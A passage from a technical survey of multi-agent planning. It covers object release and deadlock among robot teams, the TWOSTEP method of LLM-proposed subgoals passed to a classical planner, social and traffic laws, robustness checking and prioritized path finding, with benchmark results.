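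Recovery is harder when the object is out of reach. *DeCoNav-Act* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) contains 500 simulated household tasks for teams of robots, 150 of them for teams whose robots have different bodies. In some of those 150, a tall robot has to fetch an object from a cabinet at a height of about 1.25 metres for a smaller robot that can't grasp anything above 1.20 metres. Putting the object back on the cabinet would free the tall robot's hands but leave the object out of the smaller robot's reach, so the tall robot has to put it on a lower surface. Even there, the object can settle in a spot that the smaller robot can't reach. The benchmark therefore requires the smaller robot to pick up the object and deliver it.

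Wu and colleagues started each trial just before such a handover, or before one robot had to clear a space for the other. Their own agent system, using GPT-6.1 Sol, left things as the teammate needed them in 26 of 98 trials. The teammate made valid use of this in nine trials and finished the job in four. When the researchers supplied exact object positions and routes, these counts rose to 55, 39 and 33. Much of the difficulty therefore lay in finding and grasping objects, but even then the teammate did not make valid use of what the first robot had prepared in 16 of the 55 trials.

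An agent can still block another after it has released its object. Wu and colleagues had two real robots each bring an object to the same counter. When they could exchange messages, the first robot announced that it had placed its object and moved away, and the second placed its own. Without messages, the first stayed at the counter, while the second kept changing position and never put its object down. This single demonstration shows that the problem can occur with real robots, but not how often.

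An agent also needs a free place to put an object down. The table in the blocks world always has room, but a kitchen counter may not. The instructions in *A Closed-Loop Multi-Agent Framework for Robust Multi-Robot Manipulation* (2026) let a two-armed robot pick up two objects at once, but if both are going into the same container, it must place them one after the other so that its arms don't collide.

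With three or more agents, another agent may take a released object before the intended one does. Suppose the helper puts b2 on the table for the main agent, and a third agent picks it up or stacks another block on it. The third agent's action threatens the causal link between the helper's putdown and the main agent's use of b2, so the planner has to order that action before the putdown or after the use. Wu and colleagues check that a cleared space is still free when the teammate uses it, because an announcement that it is free may be out of date by then.

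In *MECoBench*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested teams of models in simulated homes and recorded how often two agents tried to grab the same object. Among pairs, agents running on InternVL3.5-241B had the highest duplicate-grab rate, at 21.9%. With a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL, the rate rose to 57.4% in teams of five. Messages between agents reduced these conflicts for most models.

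### Putting back what nobody needs

Singh and colleagues report no run without the release instruction, and no published experiment seems to isolate the effect of such an instruction. The nearest comparison is *NOPA* (Puig, Shu and colleagues, 2023), in which a helper in a simulated home guesses the main agent's goal from what that agent does, so it sometimes picks up things that turn out to be unnecessary.

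At each step, the helper considers candidate subgoals e, each a single fact such as "the plate is on the kitchen table". It gives each one a value:

V(e) = w_r · p(e) · max(L_M(e) − L_H(e), 0) − w_c · L_H(e) − w_m · (D(s₀, s′) − D(s₀, s))

Here p(e) is the estimated probability that the main agent needs e, and L_M(e) and L_H(e) are the numbers of steps the main agent and the helper would take to achieve it. D measures how much two states differ. The initial state is s₀, the current state is s, and s′ is the state after the helper has achieved e. The formula's value increases with the time saved for the main agent, and decreases with the helper's own effort and with how much further the home moves from its initial state. The weights w_r, w_c and w_m are 1, 1 and 5.

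The last term can also be a reward. Suppose the helper is carrying a spare fork. Putting it back in the drawer would take four steps and remove one difference from the initial state, so the value is 0 − 4 + 5 = 1. If the helper could also bring a plate that the main agent certainly needs, in 8 steps instead of the main agent's 30, the value would be 22 − 8 − 5 = 9, so the helper would bring the plate first. If the drawer were more than five steps away, returning the fork would have a negative value and the helper would keep it. Under this rule, the helper therefore prefers to return objects but is not required to, as it would be under a release condition.

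Puig and colleagues ran 100 test tasks in two apartments that the system hadn't seen in training, and compared the full helper with one whose w_m was 0. The helper with w_m set to 0 made 11.2% more unnecessary changes to the home, but the full helper saved the main agent only slightly more time. This is weak evidence about blocking, because a helper that guesses wrong picks up things the main agent doesn't want, and holding those doesn't block anyone. In the kitchen example, the main agent can't continue without the pot.

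Returning an object to its original place isn't always the best way to release it, either. If the main agent needs the pot on the stove, putting it back in the cupboard only adds work. The helper in *NOPA* sometimes hands an object straight to the main agent, for example an apple when the main agent is next to the fridge. A direct handover also prevents a third agent from taking the object first.

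### One knife, several cooks

Some benchmarks leave little room for agents to forget a release. In the kitchen of *Theory of Scene*, a station is closed to the other cook only during the step in which someone is working at it. Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *CoCoBench*, include 230 tasks in which each agent has its own food to slice and there is one knife for everybody. An agent that keeps the knife after slicing can hold up the rest. The coordination score for these tasks is

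(1 − c/a) · min(1, M*/L),

where a is the number of attempts to take the shared knife, c the number that collide with another agent's use of it, L the number of steps the team took and M* the number in a reference plan.

GPT-5.6 Sol completed 96.5% of these tasks and Claude Opus 4.8 completed 93.9%, with scores of 1.00 and 0.99. GPT-5.4 mini completed 10.9%. The scores need to be read alongside the completion rates, because agents that rarely reach for the knife rarely collide. Cosmos3-Nano-16B, for example, scored 0.86 but completed only 1.7% of the tasks.

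These results come from a setup in which one model has access to what every agent sees and holds, and chooses all their actions. In one run, the model detected that the second agent needed the knife for an apple while the first was still holding it, and instructed the first to drop it. Releasing objects on request works as long as the planner can tell which agents are waiting. Agents that plan separately may not be able to tell, so they have more reason to put the knife down routinely after using it.

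Agents that reuse familiar plans can block one another at shared stations. *AgenticCache* (Kim, Wu and Tambe, 2026) saves computation by letting agents reuse common sequences of plans while a language model checks and corrects them in the background. One such sequence is putting things away. In runs with GPT-5, the plan "go grasp target" led to "put into container" 59.7% of the time. Before reusing a sequence, an agent checks conditions such as how many objects it is holding and how far it has got with the task. A sequence can pass these checks and still send the agent to a cutting board that another agent is claiming at the same moment. Kim and colleagues report that this can cause contention or brief deadlocks, and that the correction may arrive several steps late, but they don't count these cases. With GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini, the agents still completed all 18 cooking tasks, so any conflicts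 in those runs can only have delayed them. The researchers suggest letting agents reserve shared resources before using them.

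## Planning the helper first and the main agent second

*TWOSTEP* combines the release condition with a fixed planning order. The helper agent plans first, as if it were alone, and the main agent then plans as if the helper had already finished. This usually takes less computation than planning for both agents together, and it guarantees at least one way to carry out the two plans without deadlock.

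### From an English subgoal to two plans

The method that Singh and colleagues published in 2024 has five steps:

1. A language model reads a description of the problem and proposes a subgoal for the helper in English.
2. The model translates the subgoal into PDDL.
3. A classical planner, which searches for plans without using a language model, finds a plan that takes the helper from the initial state to the subgoal.
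4. A program works out every environment fact that the helper's plan changes and writes the changes into the main agent's initial state.
5. The planner finds a plan that takes the main agent from this new state to the original goal.

Let i be the initial state, g the goal and g′ the helper's subgoal. Write Π(s, x) for the plan that the planner finds from state s to goal x, and E(s, π) for the state after an agent carries out plan π from s. The helper's plan π_h and the main agent's plan π_m are then

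π_h = Π(i, g′)

i′ = E(i, π_h)

π_m = Π(i′, g)

The main agent's own facts are the same in i′ as in i.

The first prompt contains the bartending example, then a problem from the current domain with one agent's plan for it, and finally the new problem without a plan. It also includes instructions to propose a small subgoal that the helper can reach "without waiting for any main agent actions". The second prompt contains the new problem in PDDL and its overall goal in both English and PDDL, which serves as a sample translation with the right names. GPT-4 took about 7 seconds to propose a subgoal and 5 to translate it.

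The language model only divides the work. It doesn't choose actions or track the state, so it can't put an impossible step into a plan. Each of the two planning problems has a single agent, so the method also works with ordinary one-agent domain files, without the changes that planning for several agents at once requires.

### A schedule that always works

The helper's plan relies only on facts that hold at the start or that its own steps make true, so the helper can carry it out while the main agent stands still. The main agent's plan starts from the state the helper leaves behind, so it can run once the helper finishes. In this schedule the main agent waits for the helper but the helper never waits for the main agent, so they can't get stuck waiting on each other.

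However, if the agents take turns like this, they save no time. To find a faster schedule, Singh and colleagues search for the best way to overlap the two plans. Let L(a, b) be the smallest number of time steps still needed when the helper has taken a of its steps and the main agent b of its own. When both have finished, L is 0. Otherwise

L(a, b) = 1 + min{ L(a+1, b), L(a, b+1), L(a+1, b+1) }.

Either the helper acts alone, the main agent acts alone, or both act. The search rejects an option if a step is impossible in the current state, and lets both agents act only if their steps succeed in either order. The execution length is L(0, 0).

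The search resembles Dijkstra's diagram of two tasks' joint progress, with diagonal moves added. Some paths lead to a point where neither agent can take its next step, and the search treats these paths as infinitely long. The path that completes the helper's plan and then the main agent's always reaches the end, so the joint plan never takes more steps than the two separate plans combined.

In the three-block problem, the helper has to unstack b2 from b3 and put b2 down. The main agent's plan has four steps. The shortest overlap is as follows.

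| Time step | Helper | Main agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | unstack b2 from b3 | waits, because b3 is not clear |
| 2 | putdown b2 | unstack b3 from b1 |
| 3 | finished | stack b3 on b2 |
| 4 | finished | pickup b1 |
| 5 | finished | stack b1 on b3 |

This takes five steps, compared with six for one agent.

Two agents could finish in four steps. The helper would pick up b1 in step 3, while the main agent stacks b3 on b2, and would stack b1 on b3 in step 4. No subgoal can lead *TWOSTEP* to this joint plan. The agent that moves b1 must wait until the other has moved b3, and the other can't move b3 until the first has moved b2. The steps don't form a cycle, so the plan would work, but neither agent could plan its part without counting on the other. A method that plans for one agent first can't produce joint plans of this kind.

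### What happens without the search

The helper's plan does not rely on anything the main agent provides, but the main agent can still take something the helper needs. Suppose Ben is the helper and Ana the main agent, in a kitchen with one knife and one board. Ben plans to take the knife, then the board, chop carrots, and return the board, then the knife. Ana's plan is based on the assumption that both tools are back in place, and has her take the board, then the knife, slice onions and return both.

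If Ana waits until Ben has finished, the two plans take ten steps. The search finds a nine-step schedule in which Ana takes the board while Ben is returning the knife. But if each cook has a queue of actions and carries out the next one as soon as it is possible, Ben takes the knife and Ana takes the board in the first time step, and neither can continue. Planning the helper first doesn't prevent this deadlock, because Ana starts before Ben is done.

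Ana's first step threatens a causal link in Ben's plan, since he relies on the board staying free until he takes it. One remedy is to give the agents the orderings the search found, along with their plans. Ana then can't take the board until Ben has returned it. Orderings are also safer than a timetable when some actions take longer than expected. The search counts every action as one time step, but chopping a carrot takes longer than picking up a knife.

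### Results with GPT-4 in 2024

Singh and colleagues tested the method on 20 problems in each of five standard planning domains. They compared it with single-agent planning and with full two-agent planning, in which the planner chooses every action for both agents. The table gives average execution lengths, and its last row gives the average planning time.

| Domain | One agent | Full two-agent planning | *TWOSTEP* |
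|---|---|---|---|
| Mixing cocktails | 64.9 | 41.0 | 64.0 |
| Blocks world | 17.7 | 13.4 | 16.8 |
| Building towers | 92.2 | 104.1 | 96.2 |
| Changing tyres | 121.4 | 121.4 | 112.3 |
| Carrying balls between rooms | 8.6 | 7.0 | 6.7 |
| Average length | 60.9 | 57.4 | 59.3 |
| Average planning time (seconds) | 569 | 663 | 564 |

The second agent saved little on average. *TWOSTEP*'s joint plans were about 3% shorter than one agent's plans, and those from full two-agent planning were about 6% shorter. The advantage of full planning comes entirely from the cocktails domain. Without that domain, plans average 60.0 steps for one agent, 61.5 for full planning and 58.0 for *TWOSTEP*.

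Full planning does well at cocktails because two bartenders have more hands and so don't have to empty them as often. The planner searches for the plan with the fewest actions, and the agents' parallel work is a by-product. In the tyre domain, which has no facts about what an agent is holding, a second agent doesn't reduce the number of actions, and full planning is no better than planning for one agent. In the tower domain, the second agent enlarges the search so much that the planner finds worse plans before time runs out.

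The planning times leave out the language model's 11 or 12 seconds. With those included, *TWOSTEP* averages about 575 seconds, slightly more than planning for one agent, so the times don't show that it is faster. The planner also keeps looking for shorter plans for up to 1,000 seconds, so the times mostly measure how long it took to run out of possibilities. The saving over full two-agent planning is clearer, at roughly 90 seconds.

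### Two agents in a simulated home

Singh and colleagues also ran four tasks in the household simulator AI2-THOR, where every movement counts as a step.

| Task | One agent | Full two-agent planning | *TWOSTEP* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put an apple, a heated egg and a clean fork on the dining table | 172.0 | 189.2 | 113.6 |
| Clear a plate, two bowls and a mug off the dining table | 201.0 | 260.0 | 147.0 |
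| Put an apple, an egg and a wine bottle in the fridge | 99.0 | 196.7 | 204.5 |
| Clear a spoon, a cup, a knife and an apple out of the sink | 44.0 | 166.5 | 54.2 |
| Average | 129.0 | 203.1 | 129.8 |

*TWOSTEP* was much faster than one agent on the first two tasks, but it took twice as long on the fridge task and slightly longer on the sink task. Overall, adding the second agent did not help.

The agents sometimes blocked each other while moving. Each had a queue of actions and could replan its path around the other, but when there was no way around, the program sent one of them, chosen at random, to a random place, and then both went back to their queues. Singh and colleagues say that these deadlocks are why *TWOSTEP* was no faster than one agent. Deadlocks hurt full two-agent planning more, because it sends both agents back and forth throughout the task. Chance also had a large effect,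 since the agents started in random places. The length of the full two-agent plan for clearing the table had a standard deviation of 248.5 steps.

The method treats an agent's position as a fact specific to that agent, so it doesn't pass the helper's position to the main agent's planner. The guarantee therefore covers the symbolic plan but not the movements needed to carry it out. In the fridge task, both agents have to go to the same door, which may be why it went so badly.

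The saving in planning time was much clearer here. After an hour, full two-agent planning was still searching on all four tasks, and one-agent planning was still searching on three of them. The paper gives plan lengths for these runs, so the planner must have found some plan in each. *TWOSTEP* took 22, 15 and 18 seconds on the first three tasks and ran out of time on the fourth.

### Subgoals written by a person

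To find out whether better subgoals would help, Singh and colleagues asked a graduate student who works with PDDL to write them for 16 problems, four from each domain except cocktails. The student took 70 minutes. The joint plans averaged 57.1 steps with the student's subgoals and 58.9 with GPT-4's. GPT-4's subgoals were slightly better in the blocks world, and the student's were better in the other three domains. People who didn't know PDDL found it hard to write subgoals, even in plain English.

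GPT-4's subgoals were therefore nearly as good as one expert's. This suggests that a stronger model wouldn't shorten the plans much in these domains, but the comparison is small and leaves out the domain where *TWOSTEP* was furthest behind full two-agent planning.

Singh and colleagues don't compare success rates in the symbolic domains, because all the methods reach the goal. *TWOSTEP* does so by falling back on one agent if a subgoal is faulty. This fallback doesn't address unhelpful subgoals that the helper can reach. The main agent then has to plan around the result or undo it, which can make the joint plan longer than one agent's plan. This may be part of why *TWOSTEP* was slower than one agent at building towers.

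### Planning around a request for help

In *TWOSTEP*, the helper plans without knowing what the main agent will do. *μ-SATPLAN* (Dimopoulos, Hashmi and Moraitis, 2012) instead lets the agent that needs help plan first. Its actions can have "external" preconditions, which it may assume another agent will make true. In the paper's example, agent A has to carry an object through a door that it can't open. It plans to pick up the object at time 0, go through the door at time 1 and put the object down at time 2, and it asks for the door to be open at time 1.

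Agent B receives A's plan, its causal links and the request. B then looks for a plan that achieves its own goals, breaks none of A's causal links and meets the request on time. To enforce the request, the planner adds a dummy action to B's plan at time 1, whose only precondition is that the door is open. Every plan B considers must include this action, so every plan it finds opens the door.

B's reply may not contain requests of its own. Otherwise, A might wait for B to open the door while B waits for A to bring the key. Dimopoulos and colleagues call replies that contain requests "nested assistance" and note that it succeeds if one agent can eventually manage without further help, but they don't develop the idea. Both methods therefore let only one agent ask for or count on the other's help, although *TWOSTEP* plans first for the agent that gives help and *μ-SATPLAN* for the agent that needs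 it.

Starting with the request has two advantages. B does only what A has asked for, whereas *TWOSTEP*'s helper acts on a language model's guess about what will be useful. B's planner is also given A's action at every time step. In one test problem, two agents each have to buy a product at a market and store it in a depot. Agent A drives a truck to the market and back, and B puts its product on the same truck, so both finish in five steps. *TWOSTEP*'s main planner is given only the state after the helper has finished, when the truck is already back at the depot. If there were only one truck and the helper's subgoal covered only its own product, the main agent would plan a second trip and the job would take ten steps.

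The disadvantage is that A may choose a plan that leaves B without one. Dimopoulos and colleagues tested a version without requests on 17 problems in which each of two agents could reach its own goals alone. In three of them, all about moving crates with hoists, B could find no plan that fitted A's first proposal. The agents therefore took turns to propose plans and kept the best joint plan so far. This solved all three problems, though it took 942 seconds to find the best plan for the hardest. It also shortened the joint plan in nine of the other 14 problems, in one case from 15 steps to 11. *TWOSTEP* has no second round. It falls back on one agent if the first subgoal fails, and doesn't look for a better subgoal if the first succeeds.

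### Adding more helpers

Bai and colleagues extended *TWOSTEP* in 2025 to several helpers and replaced GPT-4 with GPT-4o. With N agents, there are N − 1 helpers, which plan one after another. Starting from i₁ = i, helper h has the plan

π_h = Π(i_h, g_h), and leaves the state i_{h+1} = E(i_h, π_h).

The main agent plans last, from i_N to the goal g. Each agent relies only on agents that planned before it, so by the same argument, circular waiting is impossible for any number of agents. If they act one after another in the order they planned, every plan works.

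On average over the five domains, planning time fell by 50.1% with two agents, 60.3% with three and 64.7% with four, compared with planning for one agent. Execution length fell by 7.7%, 7.1% and 13.2%. Bai and colleagues rescaled the results in each domain to a range from 0 to 1 before averaging, so 13.2% doesn't mean 13.2% fewer steps. They also divided the planner's 1,000 seconds equally among the agents. If the helpers' subgoals are easy, the main agent's search takes most of the planning time, and it has to stop after 500 seconds with two agents and after 250 with four. Part of the reduction in planning time therefore probably comes from stopping sooner. Still, the plans got no longer on average, so the extra search time did little to shorten them.

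The lengths for three or four agents may be too high because, to save computation, the overlap search considers only moves by one agent or by all of them together. With four agents, it checks five of the 15 possible combinations and never lets two agents act while the other two wait. Bai and colleagues say it finds the best schedule for two agents but only an approximate one for larger teams.

Adding agents didn't always add helpers, because GPT-4o often stopped after three subgoals even when more agents were available. In the cocktail domain, Bai and colleagues increased the number of shakers from one to three, since bartenders sharing one shaker can do little in parallel.

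The search in full multi-agent planning grew quickly. With four agents, the planner found no plan for five of the 20 tower problems, as the workshop version of the paper also reports. It still found shorter plans than *TWOSTEP* in the blocks world for every team size, and in the cocktail domain for two agents.

### Robots that plan their own parts

Later systems give each robot in a team a planner and start from an instruction in ordinary language, so the language model also has to work out the goal. *LaMMA-P* (2024) divides household tasks among robots with different abilities. Its success rate was about twice that of the best earlier system it was compared with, but it assumes that the robots can see everything and that nothing else changes the environment.

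*Hierarchical LLM-Based Multi-Agent Framework with Prompt Optimization for Multi-Robot Task Planning* (Kawabe and Takano, 2026) uses three layers of language-model agents. The top agent splits up the instruction, an agent for each type of robot assigns the parts, and an agent for each robot writes a PDDL problem for a classical planner. When a plan fails, the agents use the error message to rewrite their own prompts and try again, up to five times.

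The system was tested on 70 household tasks for teams of two to four robots, using GPT-4o as its language model. It completed 95% of tasks with mostly independent parts, 84% of those with interdependent parts and 60% of those with vague instructions. *LaMMA-P* completed 93%, 77% and 45%, respectively. Without prompt rewriting, the system's overall success rate fell from 84% to 47%, but planning took 32 seconds instead of 173. Unlike *TWOSTEP*, the system can fail outright, partly because it has to guess what the user wants and has no single-agent plan to fall back on.

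Separate planning can miss a necessary step or leave a helper in the way, as one of Kawabe and Takano's examples shows. The task was to put a tomato in the fridge and turn off the light. The first plan failed because nobody had opened the fridge. In the second, another robot opened it but stayed in front of it, so the first robot couldn't get through. The second robot's body was the obstacle, so emptying its hand would not have helped. The third plan worked after the prompt told robots to move to a place that blocks nobody once they have opened something. Kawabe and Takano shared this new instruction with the other agents in the same layer, making it a general rule.

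### Planning for both arms at once

Some tasks have no helper that can act without the other agents. In *BiPOP*, Chu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) give a two-armed robot a bowl too large for one hand, so both arms have to lift it at the same time. A method that plans for one arm first would find no plan for that arm, because it can't lift the bowl alone.

In *BiPOP*, GPT-4.1 writes the problem in PDDL and a single planner schedules both arms. Every action has a duration, and the domain file sets the conditions that must hold when it starts and while it lasts. For example, an arm can't start an action while it is busy and can't grasp an object that is moving. The planner also divides the table into an area that only the left arm can reach, one that only the right arm can reach and one that both can. It schedules two actions at the same time only if they share no arm, object or area.

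Chu and colleagues tested it on 100 versions of each of three tasks in a simulator and compared it with language models that planned directly.

| Planner | Serving fruit in the bowl | Serving water | Stacking blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, whole plan at once | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1, whole plan at once | 66% | 82% | 52% |
| o3, whole plan at once | 98% | 87% | 86% |
| GPT-4.1, one action at a time with feedback | 100% | 45% | 36% |
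| *BiPOP* | 100% | 100% | 95% |

The language models that wrote whole plans often sent both hands to the same point, reached for objects outside an arm's area or tried to grasp a block with another on top of it. Some runs with feedback ended when the model classified its situation as a deadlock and stopped. The test used models from 2025, and stronger ones may make fewer of these mistakes. *BiPOP* failed either because GPT-4.1 wrote incorrect PDDL or because the planner ran out of time.

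Planning for both arms together took a second or two on the two simpler tasks. With six blocks it took 29 seconds on average, out of a total of 36, and didn't always find the shortest plan. That is still manageable for two arms and a few objects, whereas the full planning search in the household simulator was still running after an hour. The results aren't directly comparable, though, because Chu and colleagues stopped the search after a fixed time of at most 25 seconds. *BiPOP* also needs a domain file in which its designers specify which actions may overlap, while *TWOSTEP* can use a file written for a single agent.

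## Rules fixed in advance for movement, waiting and parking

Every moving agent needs floor space, and it can release one spot only by taking another. The *TWOSTEP* agents that got stuck in a simulated home had plans that assigned jobs but not positions.

When two robots meet head-on in a narrow corridor, each needs the square the other is standing on, so they are deadlocked. A robot working in a doorway makes others wait only until it moves on. But a robot that has reached its destination may stay there for good, on a square that another robot has to cross. The parked robot isn't waiting for anything, so the wait-for graph has no loop, but the other robot still waits forever.

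A fixed order for taking resources works poorly for floor space, so designers can instead set rules for which way agents move, when they wait and where they stop.

### Social laws

Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995), in *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, propose social laws as a middle way between central planning and negotiation. A social law restricts all agents' actions and is fixed before they plan. If every robot keeps to the right of the path, for example, no two collide head-on, and they don't have to negotiate. If one programmer instead plans for all the robots in a building, that programmer has to foresee every interaction and start again whenever someone adds a robot. If people program the robots separately and let them negotiate when they meet, the robots may have to negotiate at every step.

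One formal model defines a law as a set of pairs (a, φ), each of which forbids action a in any state where condition φ holds. Because the result of an action depends on what other agents do, the model gives a set of possible next states for each action. Without traffic rules, for example, a left turn at a junction may end in a new position or in a collision. A stricter law can only shrink the set of possible next states, which makes plans more reliable but leaves agents fewer actions to plan with.

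The designer lists the "focal" states, which agents may need to reach or start from. A law is useful if, for any two focal states, an agent has a legal plan that takes it from the first to the second whatever the other agents legally do. A law against all movement prevents every collision but isn't useful, because no agent can get from one focal state to another.

Shoham and Tennenholtz apply this to m robots on an n × n grid, with fewer robots than rows. Robots receive destinations at random times and must never share a square. A move takes one time unit, or c units if the robot has just been standing still.

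Under Traffic Law 1, all robots drive without stopping along one winding route that visits every square. The robots need no sensors and can't collide, but a robot may have to travel around the whole grid to reach a nearby square.

Traffic Law 2 is for robots that can sense their immediate surroundings. It lays a network of one-way streets over the grid, separated by blocks measuring 2m × 2m squares, where m is the number of robots. Traffic runs right on odd rows, left on even rows, down on odd columns and up on even columns. At a junction, the robot that arrives first goes first. Robots may turn only a small, fixed number of times before entering a block, where they follow a set route that can reach every square. A circle of waiting robots can't form around a block, because the loop of streets around it has about eight times as many squares as there are robots.

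| Law | Sensors needed | Time to reach a goal t steps away |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic Law 1: one winding route | none | up to about n² |
| Traffic Law 2: one-way streets, with a long stop inside each block | adjacent squares | t + 2n, plus terms that grow more slowly than n |
| Traffic Law 3: the same without the long stop | adjacent squares | about c × t |
| Traffic Law 5: one large circuit | none | up to 4n |

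The results for Traffic Laws 2 and 3 hold when there are far fewer robots than rows. On a grid with 1,000 rows, a trip of 1,000 steps takes about 3,000 under Traffic Law 2, and a trip of 10 steps takes about 2,010. Most of the delay comes from the long stop, which gives other robots time to reach their destinations. A robot can switch off its engine during the stop, so on long trips it uses hardly any more energy than it would alone. Traffic Law 3 is faster if c is small. Shoham and Tennenholtz therefore suggest that robots that can accelerate easily may be more valuable than an elaborate communication system.

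Under Traffic Law 2, robots may stop only when the law requires it or the robot in front has stopped, so a robot with no destination may have to keep driving. Shoham and Tennenholtz say the designer would have to add resting places. They also mention laws unrelated to traffic, such as returning public tools to their places, which makes the release condition a rule for everyone.

Finding a useful law is NP-complete in the number of states. The proof builds a chain of states in which each link offers three actions, and each action works only if the law forbids its opposite. Choosing what to forbid so that an agent can travel the whole chain is then the same as choosing true or false for each variable in a logical formula so that every clause holds, which is a standard hard problem. Finding a useful law is easier than Scharpff's problem of finding the fewest restrictions on agents' plans, because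 the model lists what can happen under each law, so a program can quickly check a proposed one. The designer also has to find a law only once. The problem becomes tractable if an agent's state is made up of a few components, such as position and arm height, and only a fixed number of laws affect each component.

### Waiting, and a planner that looks for failures

People usually write such laws by hand and can easily get them wrong. *Automated Verification of Social Law Robustness in STRIPS* (Karpas, Shleyfman and Tennenholtz, 2017) uses a planner to check them. STRIPS is the planning language built on the preconditions, add effects and delete effects described earlier. In the paper, each agent has its own goal, and a social law is a change to the planning problem. For instance, a law that agents must drive on the right deletes every action that drives on the left.

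A law can also mark a precondition as one to wait for. Normally, an agent's plan fails if a precondition is false when the agent tries to act. If the law lets the agent wait for the condition, such as a green light, the agent acts once the condition becomes true. Waiting makes sense only for conditions that the agent can sense and others can change. For example, a robot that waits to be in the kitchen will wait forever if no other agent can move it there.

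A law is rationally robust if all agents reach their goals no matter which plans they made on their own or how their steps interleave. Adversarial robustness is stricter and requires each agent to succeed even if the others do everything the law allows to stop it.

Testing every combination of plans one by one would take far too long. Karpas and colleagues instead turn the question into a planning problem whose goal is failure:

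1. Make a private copy of the world for each agent, plus one shared copy.
2. Let each action change the agent's private copy as if nobody else existed, and the shared copy too if it is possible there.
3. Raise a flag if an action is impossible in the shared copy, if an agent ends up waiting for something that never becomes true, or if a goal that an agent reached in its private copy is false in the shared one at the end.
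4. Ask a planner for a sequence in which all agents reach their goals in their private copies and the flag is up.

Any plan the planner finds is a counterexample in which the agents' individual plans would each work alone but fail together. If no such plan exists, the law is rationally robust.

In one example, cars arrive at a crossroads from all four sides and drive straight on. Each car passes through two of the four squares in the middle.

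| Law | What the planner finds |
|---|---|
| None | Cars collide. |
| Wait until the next square is free | Four cars enter the middle, and each waits for the square the next car is on. |
| Also give way to a car on the right | Four cars arrive together, and each waits for the one on its right. |
| Only cars from the north and south give way, and nobody enters a blocked crossroads | No failure exists. |

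Waiting removes the collisions but brings back deadlock, first inside the crossroads and then at its edge. The last law prevents both by giving the agents different rules, just as the dining philosophers avoid deadlock when one of them picks up the forks in the opposite order.

In this model, a deadlock is any state in which every agent is waiting or finished and at least one is waiting. The check therefore also detects a car that parks permanently on a square another car needs.

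The planner checked each version of the crossroads in a fraction of a second. Karpas and colleagues also ran the check on 66 standard planning problems with no added laws. It finished 63 within five minutes, usually in under ten seconds. They expected most of these problems to contain conflicts, so the times mainly measure how quickly a planner can find a failure, and proving that none exists may take longer. They left out problems in which an agent could not reach its goal alone, so the method doesn't cover tasks such as lifting a table together.

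*Social Laws for Multi-agent Coordination in Stochastic Environments* (Fernandez, Probine and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to actions with uncertain results and to agents that collect rewards. Each agent i works out its best policy assuming that all the others do nothing, and expects a reward of Eᵢ. A law is α-robust if each agent receives at least α × Eᵢ when all agents follow these policies. A very low speed limit might have α = 1 but an expected reward of only 4, so it guarantees 4. A looser law with α = 0.6 and an expected reward of 10 guarantees 6, so it may be better even though agents sometimes get in one another's way.

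Their smallest example has two robots in opposite corners of a 2 × 2 grid, each trying to reach the other's corner. Without a law, neither can be sure of avoiding a collision. If a law allows only clockwise moves, both arrive without colliding. A counterclockwise law works equally well, but if one robot goes clockwise and the other counterclockwise, they meet in the same corner after one step.

### Reserving places and times

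A robot can also avoid conflicts by reserving each square only for the times it will be there. *Learning-guided Prioritized Planning for Lifelong Multi-Agent Path Finding in Warehouse Automation* (2026) defines multi-agent path finding as the problem of finding paths that never conflict for robots on a network of locations, where each robot moves to a neighbouring location or stays put at every time step. In the "lifelong" version, robots receive new destinations as they finish.

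In prioritized planning, a common method, robots plan one at a time in order of priority, and each treats the places and times that earlier robots have reserved as obstacles. In effect, each robot requests everything it needs before it moves, the same rule that prevents hold and wait. Other robots can still use the same squares at other times, because each reservation covers a square only briefly.

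Prioritized planning can fail even when a solution exists. Čáp, Novák and colleagues (2014), in *Prioritized Planning Algorithms for Trajectory Coordination of Multiple Mobile Robots*, distinguish two causes. A robot parked at its own destination may block every path another robot could take, or a robot may be unable to get out of the way of one that is still moving.

Suppose a corridor has seven squares in a row and a passing bay beside square 4. Robot A has to go from square 2 to square 7, and robot B from square 6 to square 1.

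| Time step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, planning first | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| A, in a joint plan | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 7 |
| B, in a joint plan | 6 | 5 | 4 | bay | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

If A plans first, it takes the fastest route and reaches square 4 at step 2. B can't get there any sooner, so it can't reach the bay in time and has no plan. If B plans first, A is the one left without a plan. Both robots would get through if A paused for one step, but when it plans first, A has no reason to pause because it plans as if B weren't there.

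Čáp and colleagues fix this by making every robot also avoid the starting positions of robots that plan after it. They prove that the revised method always succeeds if each robot has a path that avoids the starts of all later robots and the destinations of all earlier ones. Each robot can then wait at its start, which no other robot will cross, until the earlier robots have parked, and then drive past them. *TWOSTEP* has the same fallback, since its main agent can always wait for the helper to finish. A program that searches for the fastest path usually finds a better plan than waiting.

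In the corridor, the revised method fails too, because A can't get past B's starting square. It also fails in some cases that the ordinary method solves because the later robot can move away in time. In tests on three maps with up to 60 robots, the revised method solved fewer problems than the ordinary one when starts and destinations were random. When the starts and destinations met the condition, it solved every problem, while the ordinary method and a popular technique in which robots avoid one another as they move both left some unsolved.

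A designer can lay out a floor so that every trip meets the condition. Čáp, Vokřínek and Kleiner (2015), in *Complete Decentralized Method for On-Line Multi-Robot Trajectory Planning in Well-Formed Infrastructures*, call the places where robots may stop for long "endpoints". A layout is well-formed if a robot can travel between any two endpoints without touching robots standing at the others. For round robots with radius r, the path must stay at least r from the walls and 2r from every other endpoint. Road networks usually have this property, since cars can reach any parking space without driving through another.

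The corridor is not well-formed, because B's starting square lies between A's start and A's destination. It would be well-formed if both starts and both destinations were alcoves beside the corridor. B could then wait in its alcove until A had parked, and drive through afterwards.

COBRA handles tasks that arrive while other robots are moving. The robots pass around a token that contains every robot's current path. A robot with a new task takes the token, finds the fastest path that avoids all the others, adds it and passes the token on. In a well-formed layout, every task succeeds without collisions, provided all robots start at different endpoints, no two have the same destination at once, and all follow their paths exactly. The computing time grows only with the square of the number of robots. In simulations on real building maps, robots using COBRA reached their goals up to 48% faster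 than robots that dodged one another.

### Keeping a warehouse moving when vehicles are late

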